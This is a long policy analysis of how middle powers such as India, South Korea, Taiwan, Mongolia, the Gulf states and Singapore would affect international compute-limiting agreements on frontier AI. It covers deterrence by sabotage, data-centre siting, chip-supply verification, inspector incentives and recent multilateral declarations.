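Sabotage by an outsider could also start a conflict between the two parties. If hackers from a third country disabled the cooling in a Chinese data centre, Beijing might blame Washington, the obvious suspect. An American official could deny involvement over the new incident channel, but the third country would not be part of that channel.

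Even without this complication, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe the stability of a world where states restrain one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage as "ambiguous", and rate its risk of war as high. They think it can be stable only while states can see one another's projects clearly and disrupt them easily. Both conditions must also hold for each new country with a serious AI project.

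### From Washington to Islamabad

A limit that suited the United States and China could disturb relations between countries that had no part in setting it. China judges its military strength partly against America's, India judges its own against China's, and Pakistan judges its own against India's. A change in the military balance between the United States and China can therefore affect the one between India and Pakistan, even if American officials aren't thinking about Pakistan.

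Suppose the United States and China agree on equal ceilings for AI and stop selling chips to everyone outside the deal. China would gain formal equality with the United States and keep its existing data centres, which it could use for any military purpose the deal allows. India couldn't buy the chips to catch up, and the United States would in effect have approved its disadvantage against China. India might respond by funding its own chip industry, bringing more AI into its armed forces, or building more missiles. Pakistan would see these preparations without being able to tell how many were meant for China, and would make its own.

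The last step has the best evidence. Sahar Khan, who studies South Asian security, describes it in *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. India set up a Defence AI Council under its defence minister in 2019, and has since worked on automated air defences and on AI that sorts through surveillance data. Pakistan's army is investing in surveillance, cyber operations and drones, mainly to counter India's technological advantage. In February 2026, Pakistan's air force completed an exercise in which crewed aircraft operated alongside strike drones in heavily contested conditions.

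Khan worries most that an officer in a border clash might have only seconds to decide whether an automated warning was real, and that either government might feel pressure to use its mobile missiles early if it believed the other could track them. The APLN commentary cites the May 2025 crisis as the latest proof of how fast the two countries can escalate.

Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear strategist in New Delhi, argues in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026) that a country which believes it is far behind a rival in AI may adopt an "asymmetric escalation posture", even if the rival's systems don't work very well. This usually means threatening to use nuclear weapons early because the country expects to lose a conventional war. But Sethi also argues that the danger is limited. However good its AI, no attacker can be certain of destroying all of an opponent's nuclear weapons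 in a first strike, and that uncertainty continues to deter attacks.

Neither Khan nor Sethi discusses a ceiling on compute, and the step from such a ceiling to an Indian response is the most doubtful one in the argument. Without a deal, China might build far more data centres than any ceiling would permit, so a limit could leave India better off. A full halt would probably reassure India more than Plan A would, because under Plan A China keeps building and also learns from American laboratories. Little of the military technology that Khan describes needs a frontier model, so India and Pakistan can improve their drones and radar software whatever Washington and Beijing decide about large training runs. Erica Lonergan (2025) goes further in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, where she sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence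 and uses MAIM as her example.

But inviting India into the deal would not remove the problem. Suppose every government wants at least as much compute as its stronger rival and more than its weaker one. China then wants more than India, while India wants at least as much as China, so no division of the world's chips can satisfy both. India and Pakistan would have the same dispute. The US and China can leave these disputes alone if they negotiate by themselves, but a larger group would have to settle them, or at least agree to ignore them, before anyone signed. If India joined and Pakistan did not, India would have access to chips that Pakistan couldn't buy.

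### Rules that somebody else wrote

The fifth argument, about consent, is that governments have more reason to keep a rule they helped write than one written without them. Helping to write it lets them make sure it protects what they care about most, and they can hardly call it a foreign imposition later.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives ordinary members very little say. Its two-member Executive Council decides by consensus. The council appoints the head of the technical body that runs the system, and either council member can veto that body's decisions. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. Any amendment the council agrees on takes effect for everyone.

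This would affect India's laboratories most. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who were physically present, and inspectors from either country could refuse. Sixteen H100 chips could complete a run of that size in about a week. An Indian start-up with half a million dollars' worth of chips would therefore have to give the technical body access to all its code and training data, then get permission from a Chinese official. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments.

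A member that wanted to leave would also have to give a year's notice and, during that year, destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them to a place the council approved. After that, other members could still use force against it if they found evidence of a superintelligence project. A government that thought it might want to leave one day would therefore have a good reason not to join.

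Scher and colleagues know that this is unequal, but they defend a small council because it can change the rules quickly, and they expect to add other states with significant power or leverage over part of AI development. They also say that countries with large economies and armies will join only if the deal serves their interests. Countries sometimes follow rules they had no vote on. Taiwan, for example, is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors through an arrangement with the United States. But Taiwan, unlike India, relies on American protection. Access to chips might persuade India to accept some of these terms, but it would be very hard to persuade India to accept Chinese approval of ordinary training runs.

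### An off switch for every member

A proposal called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy takes the opposite approach to the two-member council by extending MAIM so that every member can monitor dangerous AI projects and help stop them. Members would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources and gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites far from cities. Only this organisation could develop the most advanced AI. Members could use its models on monitored chips for approved purposes, and would share the resulting technologies.

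The organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in the early 1950s to manage two industries essential to war. The Community had a strong executive that could act quickly, a council of national ministers to restrain it, and an assembly that could dismiss it. In the AI version, member states would appoint the leaders for fixed terms. The organisation would punish small violations by withholding its best models, more serious ones by withholding all its advanced models, and the most serious by cutting off ordinary compute as well. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

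Member states would also have powers that the organisation could not block. A large enough minority could vote to pause AI progress. A minority could also switch off chips remotely. The proposal suggests a threshold of about 30 per cent of members for this, or three out of ten, but allows for a higher one. The threshold is low so that a group of friendly governments could not protect a dangerous project by refusing to vote. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a site on its own, in case somebody had captured the organisation.

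Over time, members would regain more control of their compute, under quotas that accounted for population and need. This would help India a good deal, since on population alone its share would be about the same as China's and roughly four times that of the United States. The proposal assumes that populous countries won't permanently accept less compute per person than others, which seems right. It is harder to see why the United States would give up its lead for such a formula.

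The proposal relies partly on pressure. European states would form an early coalition and announce, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they would act against. Their responses could eventually include missile strikes on data centres. The author defends the announcement as a warning in everyone's interest but is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. The approach would certainly lead more governments to threaten data centres before any shared institution existed to restrain them.

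### How often somebody makes a mistake

More members mean more relationships that can go wrong. Two states form one pair, three form three pairs, and five form ten. Many of those pairs are harmless. France and Britain, for example, are unlikely to attack each other's computers. But each state that can strike might misread the evidence and attack a project that was no threat.

Suppose each state independently has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistaken strike each year. With n states, the chance of at least one such strike over ten years is 1 − 0.99^(10 × n). That is about 18 per cent with two states, 26 per cent with three, 39 per cent with five and 63 per cent with ten. The 1 per cent is only illustrative, as nobody knows the real figure. For the total risk with ten states to be as low as with two, each state would have to make mistakes about a fifth as often.

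Better information might achieve some of that reduction, because a government with inspectors inside a foreign data centre has to guess less about what is happening there. But the proposal also puts most frontier compute in a few places, so a single mistaken missile strike could destroy a large part of the world's supply.

A switch that several governments must use together is much less likely to be used by mistake than a set of switches that each government can use alone. Suppose ten members each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of mistakenly voting for a shutdown, and three must vote for it in the same year. The chance of a mistaken shutdown over ten years is then only about 0.1 per cent. The switch would still be fairly good at stopping real violations. If each member had a 50 per cent chance of recognising a violation and voting to act, at least three would do so about 95 per cent of the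 time, compared with 75 per cent for two governments that could each act alone.

These figures depend heavily on the governments making mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same faulty sensor, or on the same ally's intelligence report, three mistaken votes are almost as likely as one. Three governments might also agree to shut down a rival's chips for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, people can restart chips after a mistaken shutdown, but not after a missile strike. The proposal also allows a single state to strike, so the calculation for separate triggers still applies to strikes.

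### Rules, votes and triggers

Calls to "include" middle powers can mean three things, which solve different problems. A country may have to follow the rules, it may have a vote on them, or it may hold a trigger, meaning it can disable another country's compute on its own. The Multi-Sovereign strategy offers all three, along with the shared switch, which works more like a vote.

| Problem | Following the rules | A vote | A trigger |
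|---|---|---|---|
| Haven for chips and people | Solves most of it, if inspectors have access | Helps only by persuading the state to join | No direct help |
| Doubts about restraint | Helps, because others can check | Little direct help | May reassure the holder but alarm others |
| Sabotage without rules | Sets limits and a way to settle disputes | Gives the state another way to object | Adds a possible source of mistakes |
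| Effects on other rivalries | Depends on how much compute each state may have | Lets the state contest those limits | May worsen the rivalry |
| No say in the rules | May increase resentment | Addresses it directly | Gives leverage but no share in making the rules |

A country stops being a haven when it accepts inspections and enforces the limits. It doesn't need the power to shut off other countries' chips to do this, so most countries could be bound by the rules and have a vote without having that power. They wouldn't need a veto either. If every member could block every change, the limits might stay fixed while better algorithms made them useless. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid this with a small council.

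The case for giving a country a trigger is strongest when it would otherwise have no protection against the United States and China. A small state might reasonably doubt that a vote would help if those two decided to break the rules together. The shared switch would offer it some protection with much less risk of a mistake, but engineers would first have to build one that the large powers can't disable, and no such system exists.

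Unlike most candidates, India can already strike data centres across China with its longest-range missiles, and it would keep those missiles whether or not it joined the agreement. It therefore belongs in the false-alarm calculation either way. If it were left out, it would have to decide whether to attack without inspectors' reports to consult or an agreed procedure to follow.

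## What middle powers could do inside a regime, and what they would ask for it

A compute regime would struggle without some middle powers, even though few of them have missiles that can reach a data centre in China or the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make advanced chips, or the memory and machines that chipmakers need. Other countries have land and electricity for data centres, and a few have officials whom the United States and China might both accept as inspectors. These governments would want different things in return. The Dutch government would probably worry first about lost exports. If Mongolia agreed to host American data centres, its government would have to consider the risk from Chinese troops.

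### The countries that make the chips

ASML, in the Netherlands, sells only a few dozen of its most advanced printing machines each year. Its own engineers maintain them, so the company knows where nearly all of them are. Before one of these machines can print circuits on a silicon wafer, the factory has to coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes almost all the coating equipment used in the most advanced factories, and other Japanese companies make most of the chemical. TSMC, in Taiwan, turns the wafers into processors and mounts many of them beside their memory, a step called advanced packaging. Most of the memory is Korean. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites projections that South Korea would account for about 19 per cent of the world's semiconductor output by 2025, and more than 60 per cent of its memory.

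Inspectors who visited only data centres would count only the chips that owners chose to declare. In the AI Futures Project's worst case, a hidden Chinese project has as much computing power as 500,000 H100 chips. About sixty chips of that size fit on a wafer. If forty work, a factory can make 500,000 from 12,500 wafers, which is less than a thousandth of what TSMC can process in a year. To catch a diversion that small, inspectors would need TSMC's records of how many wafers it started, how many chips it scrapped and where it sent the rest.

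Memory shipments provide a second way to count processors. Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if memory makers shipped 80 million stacks for such processors in a year, there should be about 10 million processors. If owners had declared only 9 million, inspectors would have a million to look for. The method depends on honest scrap figures. An uncertainty of 5 per cent in the number of stacks would leave 500,000 processors unexplained, more than the hidden project would need.

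Dutch and Japanese records of chipmaking machines matter most for the chips that China makes itself. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, puts China's output of AI chips in 2025 at only 1 to 4 per cent of America's (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). To estimate how quickly that output could grow, American negotiators would want to know which machines Chinese factories had bought and how many still worked. If the Dutch and Japanese governments withheld this information, the United States would have to rely much more on what China declared. The records will become less useful once Chinese companies can build the machines themselves.

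South Korea's request is the easiest to guess. According to Tran, more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix run factories there that need American equipment. The companies have relied on American waivers to get it, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw them. Seoul would therefore want the deal to guarantee that those factories can keep working. China would presumably be glad to agree, but Washington might hesitate over how much chipmaking capacity this would leave in China.

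What the Netherlands and Japan would ask for depends on the deal. Under Plan A, the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, according to Forethought's calculations from the project's figures. ASML would have more orders than it could fill, and the Dutch government would mostly want to be sure that inspectors didn't pass ASML's designs to Chinese competitors. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted, demand for new machines would probably collapse, and the Dutch government would ask who was going to compensate ASML.

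Taiwan has more to fear. In Alexander's account for Astral Codex Ten, both powers help audit the chip factories, which would put Chinese officials inside TSMC, on an island that Beijing claims. Inspectors from other countries could perhaps replace them. A worse problem follows from Tom Davidson's argument in the Forethought post. Destroying a rival's data centres achieves little if its factories can soon replace them, so each power has to be able to destroy the other's factories too, and Plan A puts American factories in special zones within China's reach. Davidson writes about American and Chinese factories, but the same reasoning applies to Taiwan's as long as most of the best processors come from there. The deal would then give Beijing an agreed reason to destroy Taiwan's most important industry. Taipei would surely want a security guarantee in return, but Beijing regards such guarantees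 as interference in its internal affairs.

None of the four could easily refuse outright, because ASML's machines contain American parts, Korean factories use American tools, and all four governments rely on American military support to some degree. But they could delay the agreement. Plan A has to account for nearly all the world's AI chips within about three years, so it would fall behind if the Dutch parliament spent one of those years debating whether to admit Chinese auditors. Friedman expects supplier states to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits. He objects that Plan A assumes these conflicts away when it calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy".

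### American data centres in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada

The AI 2040 scenario puts American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains this siting, which is part of the mutually assured compute destruction in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. American troops couldn't hold a site in Mongolia against China, but American staff could wreck the machines before they left, so China would capture nothing. Chinese staff could do the same in Canada. Both countries would then fall back on "cold storage", reserves of compute set aside roughly in proportion to what each had before the deal.

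The same post explains why the sites shouldn't be far from the rival. If they were, the owner might fight for its data centres and perhaps keep them, or the rival might decide that destroying them wasn't worth the expense. Davidson would also bar each power from keeping troops in or near the country that hosts its data centres.

Friedman objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so every American chip would have to cross the territory or airspace of one of them. Its entire electricity system has a capacity of roughly two gigawatts, and a single large data centre can use one gigawatt.

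In a hypothetical 2033 dispute, Chinese analysts suspect that an American company is carrying out a forbidden training run near Ulaanbaatar, and Beijing demands that Mongolia act. The Mongolian government could admit inspectors, cut off the electricity, seize the site or do nothing.

Middle powers would probably build the most confidence by admitting inspectors quickly. If Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a violation, and inspectors who arrive within a day would detect a real one 80 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers its estimate to about 8 per cent. If Mongolia hesitates for a week while the operators hide evidence, and the chance of detection falls to 40 per cent, a clean report lowers the estimate only to about 20 per cent. A week could also be too long because, on Forethought's figures, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal might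 take about two weeks by 2033. Washington would find the inspection easier to accept if Canada had to admit American inspectors to Chinese sites on the same terms, but it would still worry that Beijing was inventing suspicions to look around.

Cutting the power would stop the training run without damaging anything. Beijing would be reassured for as long as the computers were off. Washington would lose money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, so an outage at a one-gigawatt site would cost about half a billion dollars a week. American officials would also have watched a country between China and Russia switch off American computers at China's request. The cut might not work, because many American data centres now run on their own gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection. A treaty that relied on the host's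 switch would therefore have to ban on-site generators or give the host control of them.

If the Mongolian army seized the site, it would hold chips that stop working without regular codes from China, and American staff might destroy the chips before the soldiers got inside. The seizure would also alarm both powers. Washington would suspect that Mongolia meant to hand the chips to Beijing. Beijing couldn't be sure that the Americans hadn't already copied the model elsewhere, and it would have to negotiate with a third government that had something valuable to sell.

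Plan A depends on the host country not resisting an attack on the computing sites it hosts. If the Mongolian army stayed in its barracks, both powers could expect the machines there to be destroyed, and that expectation is what should discourage cheating. Mongolia's restraint would reassure Beijing and give Washington a precedent for Canada. But the host would be consenting in advance to an invasion, however limited. Canada would have to let American troops cross its border to reach the Chinese sites, and Trump said repeatedly in 2025 that Canada should become the fifty-first American state.

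### Whether the data centres would invite a first strike

Friedman objects to the whole idea of making data centres easy to destroy. Unlike missiles in submarines, data centres in Mongolia would not survive an attack. He argues that their owner would face "use-it-or-lose-it pressures", and that a rival might seize them, sabotage them, or destroy them on a false alarm.

The best reply to fears of a first strike is that it would protect nothing. A nuclear first strike can make sense if it destroys the missiles that the other side would have fired back. But if China wrecked the American data centres in Mongolia, the United States could still wreck the Chinese ones in Canada the next day, using soldiers or withheld codes that don't depend on the lost data centres. China would lose its own new compute whether it struck at once or waited for better evidence, so it might as well wait. A false alarm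 would also kill fewer people than a nuclear one, since the plan is for the sites to be "bloodlessly destroyed", as 80,000 Hours puts it.

This reply gets weaker the more a country depends on AI. If its armed forces need those same data centres to fight back, an attacker does gain by striking first. The owner can also "use" a data centre before losing it, by finishing a forbidden training run and copying the result somewhere safe. Nobody would try this if it took a year, but on Forethought's figures it might take about a day by 2040, so Friedman's objection is much stronger at the end of the scenario than at the beginning.

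A collapse would also hurt some countries far more than others. Davidson quotes the project's figures for 2040, in which the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. The reserves in cold storage are divided according to the shares from before the deal, which were 80, 8 and 12 per cent. In a collapse, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much, so an American president who cared mainly about staying ahead of China might not mind a collapse much. The other countries together would go from having more compute than the United States to having about a seventh as much. They could reasonably ask for larger reserves before agreeing to take part.

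Davidson also points out that the arrangement gets harder once a third party catches up. If Europe had frontier data centres, some would have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. Neither power could then stop a European project alone, so each would have to trust the other to do its share.

### The Gulf, India and the price of hosting

A company choosing a site for commercial reasons would be unlikely to pick Mongolia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. The United Arab Emirates ranked first and the United States second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, with Germany last. Most of the difference comes from how soon the data centre can start operating. A project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.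 A year's delay would reduce an American data centre's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The estimates rest mainly on public data, and the researchers trust the trends more than any single number.

India would rise from fifth place to second if it could build a year faster, but that may be difficult. Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt data centre after buying land in Mumbai, while OpenAI took thirteen months to switch on a larger first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas. Developers have still announced very large projects in India. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists sites of at least a gigawatt each, totalling 5 gigawatts in India, 5 in the UAE, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia.

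A good location for companies may be unsuitable for Plan A. American forces use an air base near Abu Dhabi, so China couldn't count on being able to destroy an American data centre in the UAE. The United States could easily strike a Chinese one, so the UAE might take Canada's place in the plan. But Iran could also strike data centres there, and its armed forces have publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the 2026 war between the United States and Iran out of their main ranking, but in their scenario of a prolonged war, the UAE falls to sixth place, about 8 per cent behind the United States.

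China has missiles that could hit an American data centre in India, but Chinese troops couldn't walk in while the Americans wrecked the data centre, because India would treat that as an invasion and has nuclear weapons. India is therefore a poor place for data centres that China is supposed to be able to destroy, but a fairly good one for ordinary monitored data centres, because neither power could easily pressure it over whom to let in.

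A host that let foreigners destroy its largest investment would want to know who would compensate it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the deal has about an even chance of breaking down or seriously deteriorating within ten years, or nearly 7 per cent a year. If every such failure ended in destruction, insurance priced to just cover expected losses would cost about $7 million a year for $100 million of equipment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Private insurers would probably not offer cover on those terms for most of the world's new data centres, so the hosts would ask Washington and Beijing to guarantee compensation.

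The host would also want a share of the tax revenue, access to the models, and new power stations that would remain if the computers were removed. It could ask for more once the data centre was running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can inspect and negotiate with a company more easily after the company has invested in its territory. They compare large hosts to oil exporters, and think even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a country influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. They add that a host doesn't automatically control the models on its soil, which fall behind without updates from their makers. Threatening to switch off a site is therefore more useful to a host than seizing it.

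A compute regime would need a host country that could let inspectors in within hours, but existing legal models for hosting restrict the host's own access. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes "digital embassies" as a way for countries to use AI infrastructure beyond their own borders. Estonia already keeps copies of government data in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the premises without permission.

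### Who could inspect

Even with monitoring equipment, the two sides would need people they both trust. Friedman points out that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the sensors, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things that might need checking, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the uses of a finished model and the amount of compute behind it.

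*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could within a few years be able to verify what happens in data centres, if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware and a "mutually verified data center" that could run checks without exposing either side's secrets. Building and guarding that data centre might suit a country such as Singapore.

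Tran calls countries of this kind "technological swing states". They have substantial technical and political capacity but can't impose rules on everyone else, and they keep some freedom to work with both powers. Tran's argument starts from the fact that nobody, including the developers, can fully explain why a large AI model produces a particular answer. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons for secrecy. Regulators therefore check procedures, using audits, certificates and disclosure rules, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trials without always knowing how they work. If two great powers can't verify each other's claims, a country with credible auditors can gain influence by doing it for them.

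South Korea is Tran's example of *delay and hedging*. It does so much business with both the United States and China that committing fully to either would be expensive, so it puts off the choice and collects exemptions in the meantime. Neither power wants to push it towards the other. Singapore practises *selective alignment*, cooperating with the United States, China and the European Union on separate tasks. It can do this more easily than South Korea because data rules and audit procedures are cheaper to change than chip factories. India's method is *normative intermediation*, which means persuading other governments to see the problem differently. When it hosted the G20 summit of large economies in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI away from security and precaution and towards development.

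Singapore has the most relevant experience for inspection, since it already runs certification schemes and audits. India's experience would be more useful for mediation, where someone has to find a description of a dispute that both sides can accept. South Korea knows more about chips than either, but its government is good at putting off decisions, so it may be a poor choice when a report is due in 24 hours. Tran does not claim that the three countries planned these strategies, or that a central position leads directly to influence. The comparison with medicines also has a weakness here, because a government, unlike a drug, might try to deceive the people testing it.

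Almost every candidate depends on one side's chips. If a Korean inspector found that an American company had broken the rules, Seoul would have to decide whether to report it. Let W be what Washington could take away in retaliation, C the harm to Korea if its silence were exposed, and r the probability of exposure. Seoul has a reason to report the violation only when r × C is greater than W. If Beijing believes that Korea would suppress half of what it finds, it will expect an inspection that should detect 80 per cent of violations to report only 40 per cent. A clean report would then lower Beijing's suspicion from 30 per cent to about 20, as the late inspection in Mongolia did.

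Inspectors from a country that depends on the United States or China can still be useful, because their dependence casts doubt only on reports that favor the side they depend on. Beijing would have little reason to believe a Korean report that cleared an American company, but very good reason to believe one that accused it. A regime could therefore pair Korean inspectors with inspectors from a country that depends on China, and accept a clean report only if both signed it. The treaty could guarantee both countries' chip supplies for several years whatever they reported, which would reduce W. Letting both powers read the same sensors would raise r.

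The outside checks that exist today serve one side. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the firm's security team is the consultant approved by the US Commerce Department for an AI computer at KAUST, a Saudi university. This arrangement is evidence that a Gulf host will accept outside checks to get American chips. But a consultant that needs the Commerce Department's approval would hardly reassure Beijing.

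Washington and Beijing have some experience with paired inspectors. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, the American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the Chinese and North Koreans chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The four countries often split two against two, and the American-led command ended inspections in the South in 1956. The same four also sat on a commission that dealt with about 22,000 prisoners who refused to go home, but India chaired that commission and had a fifth vote. India also sent troops to guard the prisoners. The commission finished its work early in 1954, and both sides complained about it.

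An inspecting country would want money for its staff, protection against retaliation, and knowledge. Its engineers would see the world's best data centres and learn what the leading companies could do. Some of that knowledge would be very valuable to companies at home. South Korea's Samsung competes with Taiwan's TSMC, for instance, so Taiwan would have good commercial reasons to keep Korean inspectors out of its factories, even if Beijing and Washington both trusted them.

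## Middle powers acting as a bloc, and the doubt that they have leverage

A single middle power can delay a compute regime or help run one, but it could not make the United States and China accept a limit they didn't want. Some researchers think a group of middle powers might be able to, but they disagree about what the group should do. Alex Amadori and colleagues want it to oppose superintelligence and punish any country that tries to build it, while a team led from Oxford wants it to train its own frontier models.

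### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues think that the United States and China together could bring every other developer into an agreement or suppress those that refused. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers reach an agreement without waiting for either country. Members would restrict dangerous AI research at home and let one another check that they are complying. They would also control exports of AI hardware and software, and limit imports of AI services from countries outside the coalition. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, members would respond with tariffs, then wider sanctions, then a complete break in trade. If that failed, they would treat the project as a threat to their security and invoke the right of self-defence.

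The same measures are supposed to make the coalition grow. Each country that joins closes another market to those outside, so staying out means losing more trade. Five small members would put little pressure on the United States. A coalition that included the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India would cover a large part of the US export market, and if one of the two leaders then joined, the other would face a coalition that made up most of the world economy.

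The early members would take the greatest risk. In 2024 Canada's goods exports to the United States were worth nearly a fifth of Canadian output, while American exports to Canada were worth little more than 1 per cent of American output. A trade war over a training run would severely damage Canada's economy but do little harm to the American one. The European Union could withstand a trade war much better, so the plan probably depends on the EU joining early. The plan's last step would also increase the number of states that might attack an AI project by mistake.

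A coalition too weak to punish the US and China could still try to change their minds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine the common assumption that pausing is against a country's own interest. A simple example shows how that could be wrong. Suppose a government expects to win the race half the time, would be no worse off than before if it lost, and thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. Racing stops being worthwhile for it once the chance of disaster passes about 5 per cent. (A government that dreads losing would also need to know that its rival had stopped.) On these assumptions, scientists who convinced both governments that the risk was 10 per cent rather than 2 might achieve more than a tariff.

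Public opinion might help. The same paper cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But American voters have no power over Alibaba, and the paper also cites a reply from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to the Alibaba chief executive's plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

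### What governments have signed

Governments have so far tried something much milder. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the margins of the UN General Assembly. The first list of signatories had 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

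Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses agreed levels of capability.

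*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, identifies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the model for this institution. The call doesn't name the IAEA where it describes the institution, but the jobs are similar. IAEA inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI agency built the same way could expose a violation by either country but couldn't punish it.

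The call falls far short of the coalition that Amadori and colleagues describe. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the call binds nobody, creates no agency and leaves the capability thresholds undefined. The leaders threatened no sanctions, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out that they did not outright ask for a slowdown.

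India did not sign, and neither did the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or South Korea. Of the four places that supply the most important parts of the chip industry, only the Netherlands signed, so the signatories would have trouble using chips as a threat even if they wanted to. The Tribune's columnist thinks India preferred to keep its options open, and he doesn't see its absence as necessarily a failure. He would like India to use the competition for markets between the United States and China to influence the definitions of "incident" and "capability threshold" before those two countries settle them between themselves.

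Trump responded the day after the launch, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would have no part in any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

France led a separate effort in November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first countries to endorse it, while Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also named Japan. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined them and promised to allow some independent testing,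 give early warning of serious incidents, and shut down systems when things go wrong.

Two of the leading American developers accepted commitments that their own government had not. This suggests that middle powers can sometimes get what they want from companies directly, perhaps because the companies want their customers. But Google and Meta stayed out, and nobody has explained who would enforce the promises. The companies also remain subject to American orders, so even a country with excellent evaluators can still need Washington's permission to get early access to American models. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that, until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing.

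### A shared frontier project

Middle powers could reduce their dependence on other people's models by building their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they do this together. Its 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. The paper uses the term "AI bridge powers" for countries that have substantial talent, data and computing power but could not sustain frontier development alone.

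Their argument begins with a dilemma. A country that uses American or Chinese models depends on suppliers that can copy its data, raise prices or cut off access. Many governments took the risk of losing access more seriously after foreigners lost access to American models in June 2026. But a country that avoids foreign models may fall behind economically, scientifically and militarily. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, reduce the problem, but Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to push to end such releases once the models become dangerous enough.

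A joint project would spread the cost of training. Serving a model costs more as more people use it, but training it costs the same whether one country uses the result or twenty do. The projections in the memo show why sharing might appeal to a finance minister:

| Projected cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
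| One leading computing cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures extrapolate past growth of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. They may be too low. A frontier developer pays for many experiments and failed runs besides the one that works, and Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. They also relay a warning from Epoch AI, the research group behind much of the data, to treat such estimates with caution.

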